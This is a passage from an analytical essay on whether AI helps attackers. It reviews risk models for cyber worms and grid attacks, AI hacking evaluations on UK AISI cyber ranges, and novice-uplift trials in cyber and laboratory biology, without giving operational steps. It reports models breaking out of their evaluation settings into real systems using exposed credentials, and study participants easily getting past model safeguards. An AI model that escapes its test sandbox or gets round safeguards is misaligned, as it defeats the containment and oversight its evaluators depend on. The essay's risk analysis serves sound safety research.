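where capability is the probability that a randomly chosen member could do it, and willingness is the probability that at least one member would want to. The chance of at least one attack from any class is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms, and multiplying that by the damage gives the expected loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only the top states can launch such a worm at first, and that there is a 2 percent chance that one of them will want to this year. If an attack costs $10 billion, the expected loss is $0.2 billion. Now suppose AI gives individual professionals a capability of 0.25, and there is a 50 percent chance that at least one of them is willing. Their p is then 0.125. Adding these professionals, who previously could not launch the worm, raises the chance of an attack from either class to about 14 percent and the expected loss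 to $1.4 billion.

This formula can understate the danger from a large class because its willingness figure reflects only whether anyone is willing, not how many are. If a quarter of hackers are capable, and ability and willingness are unrelated, a single willing hacker has a 25 percent chance of being capable, while the chance that at least one of ten willing hackers is capable is about 94 percent. The researchers write that, in retrospect, a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better.

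Under the risk model, AI of this kind would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. When survey participants estimated the outcome directly, their median probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 about tripled. Their median estimate of total damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

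The dollar figures from the two methods are hard to compare, because the risk model covers only the first major worm and the direct estimate covers all of them. Both methods point to a substantial increase, and the researchers, the median expert and the median forecaster generally agreed on the order of magnitude of the risk. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the participants had all read the researchers' 16-page briefing. The group was also small, with eight cybersecurity experts and thirteen people with strong records in forecasting tournaments in the first round, and only four of the experts in the second. Participants disagreed most about how willing states are and how capable the middle tiers are, the two things that would show which tier AI makes more dangerous.

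The survey ended in January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos. The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates too late, and can't rule out that a model like Mythos would already qualify if anyone could download it without safeguards.

The estimates assume that kind of release. Participants thought restricted access with safeguards would reduce the risk, mainly by stopping less skilled attackers, because more capable ones could probably get around the restrictions.

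### The grid attack with no single bottleneck

A second GovAI study, *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a different attack, a blackout that does $100 billion of damage. To reach that figure, the blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for about a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption caused by the worst cyberattack on a power grid so far.

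The study considers two ways this might happen. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could set off a blackout that spreads through the grid and then prevent operators from restoring power. In both cases, attackers appear to be limited by their capacity to use many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets in a coordinated way. The study found no single narrow technical step that holds them back.

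A coordinated attack on many sites requires a high success rate at each one. Suppose an attacker has to disable at least 40 of 50 sites at the same time, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If each attempt has a 90 percent chance of success, the plan works about 99 percent of the time. At 70 percent, it works about 8 percent of the time. A 70 percent success rate would be more than enough for a ransomware group, which can move on to another victim when an attempt fails.

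With the same numbers, AI could help the attacker without removing any particular bottleneck. Slightly better odds at several stages could raise the chance of success at each site from 70 to 90 percent. AI agents could also do the work of many teams at once, which would directly address the shortage of capacity. More attempts are only volume uplift for most attacks, but volume becomes part of the capability here because the attacker needs many simultaneous successes.

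Experience with state operations also suggests that coordination is a limit. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper, Sulmeyer (2026) writes that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, cope with complicated secrecy rules and assemble enough expert capacity for sophisticated attacks at scale. As a result, states have nearly always used cyber weapons for limited, tactical purposes, despite decades of predictions that they would do more. AI could add expert capacity more easily than it could fix the secrecy rules.

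GovAI nevertheless doubts that AI developers should use the $100 billion attack as a trigger for costly precautions. An AI that let less skilled attackers coordinate an operation of this size would probably pose more serious dangers in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, and outside an active conflict the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them, so the effect of making it easier for them is unclear.

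A $10 billion grid attack looks qualitatively easier and, according to the study, is a more useful basis for deciding when a model needs stronger precautions. It is also closer to the larger of the two sabotage scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, in which a state prepares to knock out a large part of the US grid and cause billions of dollars in losses, while trying to keep the damage below the level that would make retaliation certain.

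## Tests of AI models, and of people using them, on hacking tasks

The worm and grid studies had to assume what AI could do at each stage of an attack. Researchers can also measure this by giving a model a hacking task on test machines and recording how far it gets. Models have improved so fast that results from early 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. Far fewer studies measure how much AI helps people, although they could show most directly which tier of attacker gains.

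### Fifty challenges in early 2025

After surveying experts about the cost of thirteen past attacks, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on the skills those attacks required. They gave the model 50 "capture the flag" exercises, which security specialists also use to train people. In each exercise, the model had to attack a small test system and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", using at most 30 commands. The exercises came from a private collection, so their solutions were unlikely to be in the model's training data.

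Gemini solved 11 of the 50. It managed both of the simplest tasks, which only checked that it could follow instructions, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the twelve hard ones. The results also differed by skill:

| Skill | Success rate | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
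| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

DeepMind published only the percentages for each skill. The last column shows the only way to divide the 50 challenges and 11 successes that fits those percentages, assuming each challenge counted towards a single skill. The numbers are so small that one more success would have doubled the rate for exploitation or reconnaissance.

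Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did best at operational security because those tasks depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. On other tasks it often used the wrong options, invented parameters, fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations of an idea that had already failed. They concluded that it could not give attackers a breakthrough. They also list reconnaissance among the neglected stages where AI showed significant potential, which is hard to reconcile with the model's one success in nine at that stage.

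Exploitation did not remain the weakest skill for long. DeepMind's challenges came from Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates for two OpenAI models from 2026 on the same three types of task that DeepMind had used:

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
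| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular may have used different challenges, so the two sets of figures don't measure how much models improved. But avoiding detection was Gemini's best skill and GPT-6 Astra's worst. On these tasks, the newer OpenAI model was hardly better at it than the older one.

### From single tasks to whole networks

A model that can do every task in an attack separately may still fail at the complete attack, because it has to work out which task comes next and recover from its mistakes. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had started to build its own cyber ranges because capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

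One of these ranges, The Last Ones, is the 32-step corporate network that Anterola and colleagues used in their risk estimates. It simulates a small, weakly defended company, and the institute deliberately left a route through it. Earlier models had trouble moving laterally and taking data out. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack.

According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the number of completed runs. Ten runs per version are too few to show that the newer version was better on this range. But it was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. The table adds the results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far.

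| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

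The two figures for GPT-5.5 come from different news reports. The lower one is from gentic.news, which also gives the institute's results on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of them and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent. The older GPT-5.4 solved 52.4 percent and had never finished The Last Ones. So a moderate improvement on single tasks came with a change from never finishing The Last Ones to sometimes finishing it.

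This is to be expected when an attack has many steps. If a model has a 90 percent chance of completing each of 32 steps, it finishes the whole attack in about 3 percent of runs. At 96 percent per step it finishes 27 percent, and at 98 percent just over half. The real steps are not equally hard, and a model can often try again, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they show how the number of completed attacks can stay at zero while a model improves and then rise within months, which is why counting completed steps gives an earlier warning.

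### The Zero Energy result

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the builders planted no attack route, so the models had to find weaknesses they had missed.

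*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models succeeded without human help in every completed run. One GPT-6 Astra run was not completed because of an unrelated fault in the test equipment. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refer to the quickest run, which cost about $50.

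The $168 cost of a median run would pay for about 40 minutes of an expert's time at the $500,000 salary that DeepMind assumed in its cost survey. RAND's budget limit of $1,000 for an OC1 operation would cover almost six such runs, each shorter than a day. A hobbyist would therefore have had enough money and time for the attack, but could not have bought the same service, because the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

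Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the range had automated security controls but no security team to respond to an attack. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. The models had no login credentials but were in much the same position as an attacker who already had a foothold.

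Some conditions could have made the task harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access, and the range had no cloud systems or real users, which removed several common ways into a company. But the range was smaller than most corporate networks, so the models had less to search. The institute regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do.

Zero Energy therefore provides strong evidence about the stages after entry but little about entry. The same is true of The Last Ones, where every run starts from a fixed entry point. Both ranges test the part of an attack where novices with a stolen password used to get stuck. The institute plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, so that it can measure breaking in separately.

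Irregular, by contrast, found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible. Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices, but it had at least one usable weakness, and the models began with extra access. A target with no such weakness, attacked from outside, would be a harder test. Testers also have no common definition of "hardened".

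### What live defenders and real targets would change

In a real company, someone may notice an intruder and disconnect the machine. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes this happening during authorised attacks by human testers at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. One organisation's security team isolated all three machines the testers had first compromised, each within 20 minutes, and forced them off their original path. The testers then resumed on the assumption that an attacker had already got in, and poorly configured accounts and cloud permissions still gave them ways to reach privileged systems.

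This organisation's defenders were good at handling the start of an attack but much less prepared for what followed. A model that began with a foothold, as the Astra models in effect did, would have skipped the stage where the defenders were strongest. Its success would be little evidence of whether it could have got past them at that stage.

Live defence would also make speed more important. If a security team had a 10 percent chance of catching an intruder each hour (an invented figure), an attack that took 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would have about a 1 percent chance of going unnoticed to the end. The chance would be 20 percent at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, and 57 percent at its best time of 5.3 hours. Both models completed the attack in every finished run when nobody was watching, so their completion rates don't show this difference, which could decide the outcome on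 a defended network.

The risk of detection would actually vary from hour to hour. A model may spend much of its time analysing what it has found, which leaves no trace on the victim's machines, and it may set off more alarms when it works quickly. Irregular's evasion tasks come closer to measuring this problem, and GPT-6 Astra failed about half of them. Defenders could stop more than half of its attacks, because one attack can give them many chances to notice something, or fewer, because many companies would miss every chance.

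Models have also broken into real systems during security evaluations that were supposed to stay within a simulation or other controlled setting. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did this in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed credentials. These incidents show that models can break into some real systems, but they are poor evidence about well-defended ones, because a model that is free to take the easiest way in will tend to find weak targets.

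### Trials that give people AI help

Tests on a cyber range measure what a model can do alone. Measuring how much it helps attackers requires trials with people, and comparing tiers of attacker requires participants at more than one skill level.

In *CyberSecEval 3*, a set of security evaluations from 2024, Meta tested whether its model Llama 3 405B helped people with hacking tasks. It recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, 31 with experience of offensive security and 31 without. Everyone first attempted a hacking challenge with ordinary internet access, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and the model. Neither the novices nor the experts completed significantly more phases of the attack with the model than without it.

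The study had no separate control group. Every volunteer used the model second, so practice could have made it look more helpful than it was, and tiredness could have made it look less helpful. With 31 people at each level, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large effect. The result is reasonable evidence that a 2024 model did not greatly improve anyone's abilities in a short session, but it has little bearing on models that can finish an attack by themselves.

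*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), the second study, followed one undergraduate for almost a year. The student, who was also one of the paper's two authors, was given an open-source system that connects language models to standard security-testing tools. Schachner and Wachter call this "novice-but-skilled" entry because the student had never tried hacking before but had about six years of vocational experience in running computer systems.

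After practising on other challenges, the student attempted five from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge, ranging from beginner to hard. The authors compared the results with survey answers from 29 people who had tried challenges from the same competition. They conclude that AI made starting easier by providing an overview, structure and guidance. The student also explored many strategies and spent little time on each. The authors also found new problems, including deciding how far to trust the system and how much to depend on it.

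Only 31 percent of the 29 respondents said they had no experience of using AI in their work, and more than half used it to automate or assist with tasks, so they were not a control group without AI. They were volunteers from the competition's online chat and reported their own solution times. Any difference between the student and the group could reflect the particular AI system, the student's background, or who chose to answer. Schachner and Wachter sensibly avoid statistical tests, because one person can't represent a population of novices.

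Neither study compares novices, mid-tier criminals and state actors. Meta's experts were probably closer in technical skill to professional criminals than its novices were, but the experts had no criminal infrastructure or partners. The Austrian respondents described themselves as anything from beginners to experts, but they did not all receive the same AI help under the same conditions.

A better trial would randomly assign people at each skill level to work with or without AI. It would also need both easy and hard targets. Experts have little room to improve on easy targets, so novices will appear to gain more almost regardless of what the AI does. If a target is too hard for either group even with AI, neither will appear to gain anything.

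### Whether the operator's skill still matters

If a model can complete an attack alone, novices in such a trial could give it a goal and wait, and they should succeed about as often as the model does by itself. So should experts. OpenAI includes this possibility in its definition of "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. A model qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". Thesis9 reports that the institute considers the Zero Energy results evidence of this.

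On that range, the operator's skill could have made little difference to the chance of success. The 95 percent confidence interval for twelve successes in twelve runs goes down to a success rate of about 74 percent. Even at that rate, an operator who never failed would have succeeded only 1.36 times as often. An expert might still have made the attack faster or cheaper.

Skill probably matters more with weaker models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, but the institute notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different instructions. Someone who can recognize a promising lead could provide those instructions, while a beginner might stop the run or send it in the wrong direction. Expertise could therefore help most just before a model can finish alone, and its advantage could then shrink quickly.

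A beginner who relies on an AI model may not become a better hacker. Schachner and Wachter cite research in which programmers who used AI to work with an unfamiliar software library learned less about it and were not significantly faster. If the same is true of hacking, a novice could complete attacks for months and still be unable to recover when one goes wrong. On a live network, skill may matter most at that point, because someone who doesn't understand what the model is doing can't judge whether defenders have noticed it.

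The operator also has to get access to such a model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the tested version had, and vets people who want broader access for security work. A state can train its own model or steal one, and a criminal group can pay someone to look for a way around the restrictions. A novice has fewer options, so access could become a limiting stage for them even where technical skill no longer is.

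No range so far tests what a criminal does after the last technical step. The institute's simulation leaves out the company's decision whether to pay a ransom, its bank's ability to reverse a transfer, and any police investigation. A model might advise a novice on negotiating with the victim or laundering the money, but these tests don't measure whether the advice would work.

An established ransomware group already has people for those jobs, so it can turn a larger share of its intrusions into money. It could therefore gain more from a $168 intrusion than a novice would, even though the model does the same work for both. For an intelligence service, staying hidden and finding the right documents matter more. A test that ends within days, on a network that no one is monitoring, measures neither ability.

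## Biological weapons: failed programmes and laboratory trials

An AI model can now attack a computer network from start to finish, but someone who wants a biological weapon still has to do physical work in a laboratory. Biology is therefore a good test of how far AI helps an attacker who lacks materials, hands-on skill, the ability to produce enough, a means of delivery and an organisation that can coordinate the work, as well as knowledge. Researchers in biology have also run a large randomised trial of novices with and without AI, which has not been done for hacking.

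### A rich group that failed

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside any government. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult tried several times to spread botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo, but apparently made nobody ill.

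Much of the evidence on why Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed comes from interviews with former members, some on death row, for Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), *Aum Shinrikyo*. Bleek draws on that work and describes problems in nearly every part of the programme. The cult probably never had organisms that could do much harm, partly because it avoided legitimate suppliers who might have led the police to it. The head of the programme had no practical experience with bacteria, and its equipment for spreading the material was crude. The leaders also lost interest quickly. In 1990, after the police arrested three of them over a land purchase, they feared a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities.

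The cult made an estimated 450 metric tons of liquid in its first attempt, so quantity was not the problem. One member reportedly fell into a tank of it and showed no sign of illness, but the cult released the liquid anyway.

Bleek thinks obtaining a dangerous agent is the greatest hurdle for terrorists and delivery the second greatest. But he thinks Aum would probably have failed at a later stage even if it had obtained one. Removing a single obstacle would therefore have helped Aum little, just as the novice in the earlier worked example still had a poor chance of success when AI helped with only one stage.

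The same cult killed people with the nerve agent sarin, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both programmes had the same money, leaders and need for secrecy, so these can't fully explain why only the biological one failed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the interview project, said when presenting its findings that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Another possible explanation is that Aum's chemists were better prepared for their task than its biologists were.

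### Why state programmes fell short

States had far more money and expertise than Aum, but they also got less from biological weapons than they expected. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that a programme's success depends on how people organise and manage the work, as well as on information and experts. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) develops the argument and compares five programmes. The table follows the account of them in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016).

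| Programme | Result | Main obstacles, in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Could research, produce and test agents after almost three decades, but had no weapon that met military needs | Poor coordination, repeated reorganisation, low priority |
| Soviet Union | Hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, but less than its leaders wanted | Secrecy, rigid planning, distant sites, faked results |
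| Iraq | Failed | Secrecy, fear, loyalty valued above expertise |
| South Africa | Failed, though it supplied weapons for assassinations | Secrecy, lack of expertise, poor management |
| Aum Shinrikyo | No known casualties | Similar problems, without the support of a state |

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation starts from tacit knowledge. Scientists adapt published methods to their own laboratory and seldom write the changes down, so a newcomer with the same document may fail. People can pass on some of this knowledge only by working together for a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union both suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites or teams, and Aum had similar trouble when it moved from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. Alex Spelling, one of the reviewers, recounts that the US government struggled in the early 2000s to reproduce a material for its Trident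 nuclear warheads because people with the necessary skills had retired.

Organisation matters on this account because people have to meet and share what they know. A secret programme makes that harder by splitting people into separate groups, picking them for loyalty, and giving them reason to hide their mistakes. Criminal hackers also need secrecy, but they can work with strangers by exchanging finished tools, which replace much of the skill a user would otherwise need.

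The strongest objection in the reviews comes from Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, who points out that the book never defines success. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, and he thinks it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town. An army wants a weapon that it can aim, works predictably and spares its own troops, but a group that only wants to kill many people can do without most of that. Some of what limited the American and Soviet programmes may therefore be no obstacle to terrorists.

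Hymans also asks how the Soviet Union achieved so much if its organisation was so bad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits its long tradition of research in the relevant sciences. That seems plausible, and it suggests that bad management limits a state with many capable scientists less than it limits a group like Aum. But the five cases differ in too many ways to separate the effect of organisation from those of skill, money and time.

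Philip Egert, another reviewer, points to motive as a limit. A terrorist group can often do more damage sooner with explosives, so it has little reason to spend years on a biological weapon that may not work. Many hackers make a similar choice when they use stolen passwords instead of zero-days. An AI that made biological weapons somewhat easier to develop would therefore change a group's behaviour only if those weapons then compared well with the alternatives.

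### The reply from RAND

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that treating tacit knowledge as an obstacle gives false security. That security rests on the idea that a chatbot can't pass on what nobody can put into words. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they reason that what people call tacit knowledge is a bundle of separate abilities, and that an AI can describe each of them in words. These include obtaining materials, choosing between alternatives and working out why something went wrong.

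Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training, learned largely from the internet, and solved practical problems as they came up. They think his work was more complex than handling animal viruses in a laboratory. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a biological test case and judged the models' guidance accurate.

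The Breivik case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work alone, but he worked with chemicals. If Danzig is right about the difference between chemistry and biology, success with one is weak evidence that someone could succeed with the other, and Aum's record fits Danzig's view. Breivik is also a single success, and people who tried something similar and gave up are much less likely to be documented.

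The test of the AI models has a different weakness. A novice needs accurate guidance to learn from a model, but also has to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and do the work. Brent and McKelvey's criticism of existing safety tests is more persuasive. In the June 2025 version, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, they argue that benchmarks overlook how AI can help people who are already skilled. Skilled people have less hands-on skill to acquire, so good advice could help them more.

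*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) could narrow the disagreement by dividing tacit knowledge according to how long it takes to learn. A novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. Jia and colleagues, who work with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and they warn against treating inexperience as a defence.

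If they are right, both sides could be describing real skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from ambitious programmes that kept running into new problems, where years of experience would matter most. The two sides would then disagree about which of these skills a dangerous attempt requires, and none of the programmes she studied was designed to find the minimum needed.

### Studies on paper and at a computer

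The first studies of AI and biological weapons tested planning, with no laboratory work. OpenAI published a study of biology experts and students in January 2024 and found that GPT-4 improved accuracy mildly at most. At about the same time, RAND (2024) reported that the models' troubling answers mostly repeated information already on the internet, and concluded that the models did not measurably change the risk of an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, likewise found no immediate risk in the available research, but described much of that research as speculative or methodologically weak. These findings apply to models that are now about two years old or older.

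Models from 2025 had a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, either with several AI models or with the internet alone. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it.

That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are correct answers divided by incorrect ones. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, roughly three and a half times as high, but the novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

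Expert scores were available for four of the eight sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. On a test of practical virology problems, for example, the novices averaged 27.7 percent and the experts 22.2 percent. Part of the difference may come from effort, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while Zhang and colleagues gave their novices ample time. Ten people without a scientific background did all the multiple-choice and written problems, so the comparison with experts reflects those ten more than novices in general.

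AI gave no advantage on one set, a long design problem in virology. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper on which the problem was based, and they suspect that this removed the AI's main contribution, finding the right source. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models averaged 49.2 percent and the novices with AI averaged 25.3 percent. The novices evidently didn't make full use of the models' ability, even when they only had to write down an answer.

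In a widely quoted finding from the same study, 89.6 percent of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered participants. But they got this figure by having AI systems analyse what participants had written, and participants may have had difficulties they didn't mention. The participants were also answering test questions, many of which a model could reasonably treat as ordinary science. Some had experience of testing AI models, which would make them better than most novices at getting answers.

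By contrast, the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models available only through their developers often refused risky questions, or a separate filter blocked the questions. The two studies used different models and requests, so both findings can be correct. Neither measured how often a person with a harmful plan would get help if they kept asking over several months.

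### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether the help carries over to physical work. In the summer of 2025, it gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in. Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group each one came from. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the result in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

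The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did.

So few people finished because the researchers deliberately made the tasks difficult. Participants received a goal but no instructions, had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could not ask anyone for help. Assembling DNA and producing the virus proved much harder than expected. But more than half of the internet group grew cells, which many experts had thought would depend on skills learned from a mentor. That one result favours Brent and McKelvey, because people without a teacher acquired a supposedly tacit skill within weeks.

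In some ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. Half of the participants were studying biological sciences. Active Site provided the laboratory, equipment and supplies, and participants did not have to join the tasks into a single project. The trial therefore did not test whether AI helps with obtaining materials, which Bleek considers the greatest hurdle, or with organisation and delivery.

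#### What nine successes can show

Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Before it began, the researchers assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would succeed. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. Experts and practised forecasters, asked separately, were also too optimistic, predicting 12 and 27 percent.

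If AI had doubled the odds of success, the internet group's 6.6 percent would correspond to about 12 percent with AI, or nine or ten people instead of five. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size, at the success rate they observed, would detect a doubling of the odds only 36 percent of the time and a tripling 73 percent of the time. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for a statistically significant difference.

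Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. The estimated chance that AI helps at all is about 86 percent. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

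A 1.42-fold gain on each task could add up over a long project, but the trial shows no sign of this. If the gain applied separately to three tasks in a row, completing all three would be nearly three times as likely. The trial's estimate for the three core tasks is only 1.32.

#### Getting further without finishing

The AI group did get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. These results are not independent, because anyone who completes a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry forward. A model designed for ordered steps gave a probability of 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task, that AI helped people advance.

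AI helped most clearly with growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was statistically significant.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* interprets its results as showing that a large effect is unlikely and a modest one possible. That seems fair for the models and users of mid-2025. Partial progress does not produce an attack if the person never completes the last stage. But a novice with more than eight weeks could keep trying, and one who gets stuck near the end has less left to learn.

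### How much the bad advice mattered

Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI users also grew less confident during the trial that the models were helping. This may be because novices need to see a technique done, which would support the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier, or because the models gave them wrong answers.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, tested the second explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, beginning with the DNA task, which required participants to choose suitable materials and a method at a computer before doing any physical work. The original study had counted 56 of 60 people as requesting the correct materials, but many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong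 ones. Hands-on skill had looked like the limiting stage because only 12 went on to succeed.

The table gives the corrected figures, with the last column calculated from them.

| Point reached in the DNA task | People in the AI group | Share of those at the previous point |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used suitable materials and method in their last attempt | 29 | 48% |
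| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

On the original count, about one in five people who had chosen correctly succeeded at the physical work. On the corrected count, 41 percent did, and nearly twice as many people failed because of a wrong choice (31) as because of the physical work (17). If perfect advice had led all 60 people to the right choice and the same share had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The true gain would probably be smaller, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers.

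Rodriguez, Mak and Admans conclude that part of the low uplift came from the models' mistakes. But most participants who had everything right on paper failed in the laboratory. They may have lacked skill or time, or received further bad advice about the physical steps.

### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found, and give better answers to badly worded questions. Both changes should especially help novices. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably show a larger effect, at least on the DNA task.

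Nobody appears to have published such a repeat, so it is not known whether the gap between computer tests and laboratory work has narrowed. The only other hands-on study with a similar design is *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States in which ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a routine exercise with bacteria. It is too small to settle the question. There also seems to be no published laboratory trial with trained biologists, a group Brent and McKelvey think safety tests neglect.

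The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports that the Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Several generations of models can appear in that time, so laboratory results describe models that are already out of date when the results are published.

Tests without a laboratory are quicker, and they suggest that models still perform poorly on some everyday laboratory decisions. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses 149 cases in which scientists adapted a published procedure for a real experiment, and tests whether models can make the same kind of change. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2 percent, and the other eight scored between 34.1 and 47.1 percent. Adapting a procedure in this way is close to the unwritten expertise that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. A model that could do it reliably would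 supply part of what she thought only colleagues could provide.

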